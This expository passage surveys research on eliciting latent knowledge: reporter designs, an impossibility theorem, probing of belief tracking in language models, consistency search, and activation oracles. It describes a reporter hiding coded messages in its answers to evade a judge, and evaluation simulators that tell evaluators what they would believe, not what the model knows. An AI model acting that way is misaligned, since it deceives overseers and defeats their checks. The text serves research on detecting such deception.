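In the largest group of prize-winning proposals, the reporter is rewarded when its answers help another model with a task, such as predicting future footage. If the other model has no other source of information, everything useful has to reach it through those answers. A direct translator can pass on what the predictor has inferred, while a human simulator passes on only what a person would conclude.

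In the coin example, suppose the other model has to predict the eighth flip and receives only the reporter's answer about whether the coin favours heads. That model's average loss is 0.91 bits with the judge's answer and 0.86 bits with the honest one, so the honest answer gets the higher reward.

The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter could hide messages in its answers (steganography). Seven flips have eight possible counts, so a reporter could always give the judge's opinion but phrase it in one of eight ways to indicate the true count. Once the other model had learned the code, its loss would fall to 0.85 bits, slightly lower than with a plain honest answer. The reporter could also use its answers as an arbitrary code on questions where people are unsure.

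Entrants proposed removing differences in wording, limiting the number of possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. These restrictions make a code harder to compute, but the Center describes a way around them. Many worlds are compatible with what a person has seen, and the reporter could describe whichever one encodes its message. It might encode the message in details unrelated to the vault, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

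Trainers could avoid irrelevant questions, but footage also leaves some relevant facts open, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter might then answer "yes" or "no" about tampering according to what its code required. The Center awarded these proposals prizes because its objection also assumes that a reporter could compute such a code efficiently, which is unclear.

*ELK Proposal* describes another way to make prediction depend on communicating with a person. The predictor must do part of its computation inside a fixed model of the human who labels the training data. It writes its intermediate results into the simulated human's beliefs, lets the simulated human reason for a while and then uses the output. If the simulated human reasons best with an accurate picture of the scene, training rewards the predictor for providing one.

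Evan Hubinger suggested a counterexample in which the predictor shows the simulated human what imaginary extra cameras would record. On the training cases, this could be as useful as an honest description, but a sufficiently clever theft could fool the imaginary cameras too. The Center gives a stranger counterexample, in which the predictor describes an invented computer in the corner of the room whose output will determine what happens next. The simulated human then works through the computer's calculation, which the predictor needed anyway. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90% probability that no simple design without counterexamples exists.

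### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. It represents the environment as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The variables include the agent's decisions and the score that training rewards. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the policy with the highest expected score no matter how the probabilities in the environment change.

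An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if the agent's own model makes it at least as probable as any alternative $y'$:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y'\mid o),$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes. An honest answer can be false if the evidence is misleading. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable agent with enough information are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty during training. The difficulty is how the agent will behave in new situations.

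In this model, an evaluator rewards answers that match its best guess. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator.

The impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. For example, a model might learn to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. If it is later given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, it may report the flaw or predict that the engineer would approve the code.

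The researchers assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that questions refer to those variables unambiguously, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the mismatch between human and machine concepts that makes direct translation long. Even without that mismatch, correct feedback in training is not enough to ensure honest answers. The result about learnable mistakes also requires an environment with a single decision and a single score, where the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities and the decision affects only the score. It holds for almost all such environments.

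The impossibility theorem depends mainly on the assumption that a training method may return any agent that performs perfectly in training. If a dishonest agent does so, the method may return that agent. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, because the network's design and any penalties on size or computing time make them easier to reach. A compression penalty can decide between agents that perform equally well in training, but as the example with the judge showed, it may favour the human simulator.

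Developers may also not need to be certain that any particular reporter is honest. Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. One honest reporter could then be enough. The method would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

Friedl and colleagues limit their conclusion to feedback-based training methods that depend only on the agent's behaviour. If two agents gave identical answers, a method that inspects their internal states could still prefer the honest one. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods for future work. The results in *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* are somewhat encouraging, because methods based on interpretability improved an auditor's performance over a simple baseline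 in every setting.

Inspecting internal states does not by itself remove the ambiguity. In the coin example, researchers might find one part of the state for the predictor's count and another for the judge's. A probe trained only on runs where the signs agree could learn to read either count. To tell the two counts apart, the researchers would need runs where they knew the right answer and the judge would get it wrong.

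Christiano and colleagues considered producing such cases for the vault by having a person tamper with the camera and then label the result. If the camera software had 100 flaws, the person might exploit one that a viewer didn't think to check. A reporter that imitated the viewer would give wrong answers, but one that imitated a person careful enough to check all 100 flaws would get every label right. That reporter would fail later if the AI system exploited a physical effect that no human knew about.

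## Whether language models keep a person's belief apart from the facts

An honest reporter can work only if the predictor's internal state keeps the facts separate from what an observer would believe. Researchers can look for this separation using stories in which a character misses something. Because they wrote the stories, they know both what is true and what the character believes.

### Stories in which a character misses something

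The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced such stories in 1983 to test children. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. The story works like the Sally–Anne test.

In 2024 Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two fairly small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes on the models' attention heads could read off both the protagonist's belief and that of a reader who knew everything. In Maxi's story, the protagonist's belief would stay at "blue" while the reader's would change to "green". Zhu and colleagues also altered these representations, which substantially changed the models' test performance. The models therefore seem to have used the information, but the experiments did not show how they worked it out.

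Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation a model uses to track what characters believe. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. Unless stated otherwise, neither character sees what the other does, so Bob believes that the bottle contains beer, and the right answer for what he believes is in the cup is "unknown". A second version specifies who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla, the right answer about the cup becomes "coffee".

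Most of the models tested did poorly, especially when the correct answer depended on who could see whom. The table gives the accuracy of six of them. "Instruct" marks models trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Neither character sees the other | Story says who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
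| Gemma-3-27B | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

The researchers analysed the three models that scored above 80% in both versions, using only stories that each model answered correctly. Their findings therefore describe how these models succeed and may not explain why others fail.

### How the network looks a belief up

The three models rely on a step that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The network makes two copies of a reference, which works like a label. One copy, the address, sits beside some information that may be needed later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the network will need that information. Attention then compares the pointer with the available addresses and fetches whatever sits beside the one that matches. In a transformer, the attention that position $t$ pays to an earlier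 position $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t\to s}\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where the network computes the list of numbers $q_t$ from the pointer and $k_s$ from the address, and $d$ is the length of these lists. A matching pair gives a large product, so nearly all the attention goes to the right place.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. While reading the story, the network has labelled each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. It has also copied the labels of each character and object to the position of the matching drink. When the question names Carla and the cup, the network copies their labels to the last position in the text. A first lookback uses them to find the matching drink and retrieve its label, "second". Another uses that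 label to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by patching, with 80 pairs of stories per experiment. For the last step, they wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, so that the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the network's state at the last position from this story into its processing of the original. In Llama-3-70B, copying the state after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because by then the state contained the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The patched state evidently contained the label "first", and the network used it to select the first drink in the original story.

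The researchers also swapped the labels on the characters and objects. When they let the change spread through the network, the answer stayed the same, as it should if pointer and address change together. When they instead held the state at the drinks' positions fixed, the pointer led to the wrong drink and the answer flipped.

A third lookback handles sentences about who can see whom. In a story where one character could not see the other's action, the researchers replaced the model's state at the visibility sentence with the state from a story where she could. This changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink between layers 10 and 23. Copying the state at the question and answer positions worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither change was enough alone but both together worked, which again suggests that a pointer has to match an address. The researchers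 are less sure what this lookback fetches, but their evidence points to the label of the character being watched.

This is unusually good evidence about an algorithm, because patching produced the particular wrong answers that the algorithm predicts. But the algorithm differs from the way Bob would form his belief. If Bob watches Carla pour the coffee, he learns what is in the cup as she pours. The network reads about the pouring first, then reads that Bob could see Carla, and connects the two later still. It also finds the drink by its place in the order of the story, which Bob doesn't use. The algorithm is therefore a way of keeping track of a text, which makes it a shortcut, though a fairly general one.

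One would also expect this of a transformer, since it can consult its record of earlier words. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the network can't predict which question is coming, so it labels anything that might matter and works out the answer once the question arrives. With ten characters and ten objects, it would have to work out 100 beliefs in advance, most of which nobody will ask about. If a network postpones this work, a researcher who probes it before the question arrives may find a record of who did what and who was watching, but not of what each character believes.

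The stories can't test false beliefs, because each container is filled once and a character either knows what it holds or has no belief about it. The prompt also states the rules for forming beliefs, including that a character learns of an action only by performing or observing it. To check the result on mistaken characters, the researchers used BigToM, an existing set of stories with true and false beliefs. Llama-3-70B appeared to use the same kinds of lookback there, but stored the labels in different parts of its state. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all of the same interventions.

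### One record with two ways of reading it

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how language models handle characters with false beliefs. The models read that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, then completed a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true. The researchers looked for a small part of the models' internal state that controlled the answer, meaning that copying in the same part from another story would change the answer to that story's colour.

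The same part of the model's state, which Steele and colleagues call a slot, recorded both Anna's belief and the real colour. When they found the slot using questions about belief, it also controlled answers about reality, and the reverse was also true. On three models, it kept between 87% and 95% of its effect when applied to the other kind of question.

A different part of the network's state, at the end of the question, separated belief from reality. Steele and colleagues call it a router because it determines which of the two colours the network reads out. They tested this by copying the router into the original story from a story about another object with another colour. The network then gave the original story's believed colour if the router came from a question about belief, and its true colour if the router came from a question about reality. This worked in every case, and the network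 never gave the other story's colour. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

In one of the models, a linear probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the word came from the clause about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But changing the slot at that position did not change which of the two the network reported, so the probe alone would have misidentified where the network's answer is determined.

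The same slot also holds beliefs the model has to infer. In another story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben repaints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Changing which painter Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of her belief in 99% of cases. When the text stated a belief, adding a clause about what the character could see never changed that model's answer. Yet in models without instruction training, the part of the state that controlled one kind of belief, stated or inferred, largely controlled the other too.

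For the vault story, this would mean that a model has one way of storing "gone" and "on its pedestal" and two ways of selecting between them, one for the guard's belief and one for the facts. This is enough to predict what a mistaken guard will do while keeping track of the diamond. It also takes less space than two complete records, although the experiments don't show that limited capacity produced this arrangement.

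The evidence comes from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters completing short sentences about colours and materials. Steele and colleagues did not test whether the models could predict what characters would do because of their beliefs, as a full agent model should. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small language model, that support answers about world knowledge and about people's beliefs, and follows them through training. As the model got better at these tasks, blocking the corresponding heads had a larger effect. Since this happened during ordinary training on text, learning to predict words seems to be enough to produce some separation between people's beliefs and the facts.

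These experiments show that a network can represent a fact while making predictions about someone who is wrong about it, but they do not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. The reality router always selects facts that the narrator has stated or implied, so any attentive reader would accept the same facts. A reporter that imitated such a reader would give the same answers as one that translated what the network itself represents as true.

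### Small changes that break the tracking

A model can score well on false-belief stories by following their usual pattern. In a study summarised in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski tested models on forty new stories, written by hand so that the models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories that removed the false belief. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who has not looked inside believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original, often failed to infer that the person would now know the bag contained popcorn.

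The model may have applied a rule that people believe labels. Or it may have tracked the person's belief correctly but failed to infer that people can see through a transparent bag, which a model trained only on text has never done. The wrong answer alone isn't enough to determine which fault caused it.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Steele and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 made no errors on their basic test of who saw what. The test's controls are still useful because they show how a weak model can look competent. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter the character saw was the last to act, because the model was partly repeating the latest colour. On harder stories about what one character thinks another believes,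 a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour and 28% when it mentioned two.

Prakash and colleagues also extended their stories to three characters, three objects and three drinks. All three models they had analysed still succeeded when nobody saw anybody else, but none could consistently solve the version with sentences about who saw whom. Lookbacks can in principle handle any number of characters, so either the models apply them less generally than a written algorithm would, or a step that works for two characters does not extend to three.

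### Searching for truth by consistency

If a model still represents the facts while predicting someone who is wrong, reading them out without labels requires a property that distinguishes them from everything else in the model's internal state. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed logical consistency. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so a probe for truth should assign the statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one.

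Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering "yes" ($x^+$) and the other "no" ($x^-$). It collects the network's activations for both and adjusts them so that the probe can't simply detect which word the text ends with. Then it trains a linear probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises inconsistency and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5, though also consistent, give 0.25. Training the probe requires no labelled answers, but the finished probe may have "true" and "false" reversed, and a few known answers are needed to check this.

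Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth also have this property. For any feature $h$ that is either 1 or 0 for each question, setting $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ makes both terms zero. The feature could be whether the diamond is in the vault, whether the guard thinks it is, or whether the question has an even number of letters. The answers of a mistaken person or a human simulator can therefore be perfectly consistent too.

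The proof shows that such probes exist. To see which ones training finds, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive. They added the word "banana" to a random half of the prompts and "shed" to the other half. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes learned to tell "banana" from "shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. Each prompt also gave Alice's opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. In another test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and the task was to identify the topic of an article. On articles about companies, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion, and they differed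 from the others only in their random starting values.

The facts were still present in the network. A plot of the activations showed that they divided first by what Alice thought and then, less clearly, by whether the review was positive. The method found whichever difference was larger. Simpler methods that only look for the largest difference gave similar results, which suggests that consistency contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that, once the adjustment has removed the most prominent difference between the two texts, the next most prominent one is knowledge.

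These prompts made Alice's opinion hard to ignore, and an instruction-trained model followed it as clearly only when the prompt repeated it emphatically. But Alice's view and the truth disagreed about half the time, so the experiment directly tests which one a probe follows, and that distinction matters for honest answers. The probe found by the consistency method often followed Alice's view. Christiano and colleagues had hoped consistency would make an honest reporter easier to specify, and the result supports their worry that a predictor of what people would say may satisfy the same conditions.

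### Models trained to err for one speaker

Labels on easy questions might work where consistency alone fails. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, a model checking sums accepts a result only if the first digit is one too high, and a model asked whether one sentence contradicts another answers yes whenever a word such as "not" or "never" appears. The researchers made 96 such models from eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

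They then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name and applied them to prompts with Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either, but in Bob's prompts the two differ. In the hardest test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's.

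Early layers held little useful information, and probes on late layers became unreliable when the name changed. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing, on the questions it was trained for, was at least 95% of the largest advantage at any layer. This was usually a middle layer, where the network seems to represent the right answer before it computes the answer it will give as Bob.

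They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The share of the truth that a probe recovers is then

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}},$$

where the floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers with Alice's name in the prompt. The best method recovered 89% of this gap when only the name changed. In the hardest test it recovered 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The figure varied a good deal by subject, from 92% for judging the sentiment of a text to 40% for a set of science questions. (This leaves out two subjects, capitals and authors, where the floor and ceiling were so close together that the figure means little.) Contrast-consistent search recovered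 54% in the same test when it used Alice's easy questions, and only 15% when it used all the questions.

So the models usually kept the right answer in a readable form while giving the wrong one. This may not apply to other models, because these had learned the right answers first and Bob's mistakes afterwards, through a small adjustment to their weights. A model that had predicted mistaken people from the beginning might store the facts in a less readable form.

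The test also gives the probe an advantage that it would not have in the vault problem. Alice's easy questions include many that Bob gets wrong, so the training labels already rule out a probe for Bob's opinion. Researchers could imitate the vault problem by training probes only on questions where Alice and Bob agree, then checking whose answers the probes match when the two disagree. They would still need to know who was right. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not use questions too hard for human experts, because they would have had no correct answers to compare with. A probe that tracked a competent person's judgement would therefore have scored as well as one that tracked the truth.

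### Asking a second model about the first

A linear probe answers one kind of question, whereas a reporter should answer many. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained something closer to a reporter. They gave a language model a hidden instruction, such as to imagine it is a pirate, followed by an ordinary request, and saved its activations from a middle layer. They fed these activations to a copy of the model, called a decoder, along with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" The researchers trained the decoder to give the answers that another language model had written after seeing the instruction.

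The decoder could have succeeded just by recovering the words of the instruction, so the researchers often withheld the activations at those words. It then had to rely on the instruction's effects on the activations for the rest of the text. After training on 16,732 examples, the decoder was on average 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes at reading facts about a named subject. It was also 10.8 points better than GPT-4 at working out hidden instructions, although GPT-4 was given both the user's message and the reply.

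Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained similar decoders on about a million examples. To Pan and colleagues' questions they added yes-or-no questions about texts and the task of predicting the words before or after a given stretch of activations. They insert an activation $v$ from the model under study by adding its direction to the oracle's own state $h$ at a placeholder:

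$$h' = h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Rescaling $v$ to the length of $h$ keeps the result in a range that the oracle can handle.

Almost all of this training has the weakness that Christiano and colleagues described. The correct answers come from text that a person could read, so a decoder that reconstructs the text and answers as a reader would can do as well as one that translates the state. The tests are more demanding. In one, from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a model has learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The word is not in the prompt or the training data, so it has to come from the model. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In a second test, a model followed coded instructions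 that it was trained not to reveal, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

A reader who had only the prompt would fail the secret-word test, so the oracle must be getting information from the activations. This makes the test better evidence for translation than most, though only of a simple kind, since the secret is a common word that the researchers chose.

### Invented answers and reconstructed text

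Later tests were less favourable. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied the published oracles to a model that writes out its reasoning. About half of the answers were too vague to check, and others included fabricated details stated with confidence. In a counting problem about plates, for example, an oracle referred to the letters in "banana".

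One of their experiments comes close to distinguishing an oracle that translates a model's internal state from one that only reads the model's text. They gave a model either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing, and collected 54 stretches of its reasoning that could appear in either case, such as the beginning of a sentence about what had to be done next. The model's state differed between the two versions of each stretch, even though the words were identical, because it had read different problems. An oracle that translated the state should therefore sometimes have given different answers. The oracle they tested gave the same answer to both versions for 53 of the 54 stretches. It never correctly identified the missing fact, and when nothing was missing, it reported that something was 59% of the time.

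The matching answers make it likely that the oracle relied mostly on the words, but the difference may still have had some effect, since a yes-or-no answer can hide a small change in probability. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, attributes many apparent successes to this "text inversion". Text inversion doesn't explain every success, however. When the researchers shifted a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the shift before the text visibly changed.

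An oracle may also answer from information in its own weights rather than from the activations it receives. It starts as a copy of the model it examines, so the two share most of this information. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about political topics on which the Chinese model Qwen3 withholds information. The oracle described the withheld facts, but a version that received no activations revealed them even more readily. Training it as an oracle had made it less likely to withhold them. Shared weights can also hide a model's traits from the oracle. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles made from models that already had an unusual habit rarely identified it.

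Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these faults. They replaced Pan and colleagues' questions with questions about what a model would write next, chosen so that the text so far would not reveal the answer. With this and other changes, the oracle's overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where zero means chance. Its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but the researchers say it still often invents them.

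They also found that some earlier results understated what oracles can do, because the oracles tended to answer "no" to everything. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle was right only half of the time, but it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user than when it wasn't (AUROC 0.83).

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if its users could tell when it was wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on secret words, which they got right between 17% and 65% of the time. Asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful signal. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the oracle gave the same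 word worked much better. Bauer and colleagues had similar success on secret words. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only about a fifth of cases still had an answer.

Agreement of this kind protects well against randomly invented answers but not against a reporter that consistently reports what a person would believe, since it would give the same wrong answer every time.

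### Cases that nobody can grade

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they wrote the story, chose the secret word or could do the sum. They could therefore set up cases where one person, such as Anna, Alice or Bob, disagreed with the truth, and see whether a method followed the person or the truth. The experiments cannot show how a method behaves when the model has worked out something that none of its graders knows, which is where a human simulator and a direct translator would differ.

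Mallen and colleagues describe a partial substitute, in which only non-experts supervise a model and experts check its answers afterwards. This creates a real gap between what the trainers know and the truth, but only on questions that some expert can answer. Researchers could go a little further by recording a reporter's answers to questions nobody can answer yet, such as the result of an experiment still in progress, and grading them later. But a reporter can answer correctly either by translating the model's prediction or by imitating an expert who would have guessed the same, so the useful cases would be those in which the experts guessed wrong.

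None of the experiments varied compression directly, so its effect also remains open. They did compare models of different sizes, but the results do not favour a simple version of the first position. In Steele and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter models failed to keep track of who had seen what, and the 7-billion-parameter models succeeded. If a shortage of room made models treat beliefs and facts separately, the smaller models might be expected to do so more clearly. However, larger models also predict better in general, so comparing sizes can't isolate the effect of having less room.

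A cleaner experiment would be to train several large models of the same size on the same text, with different penalties on how much information their internal states hold. Researchers could then check whether models that predict equally well all still have separate routers for belief and reality. They could also train each model to predict Bob's mistakes and measure how much of the truth a probe recovers. This would show whether a strong penalty removes facts the model does not need to predict Bob's mistakes.
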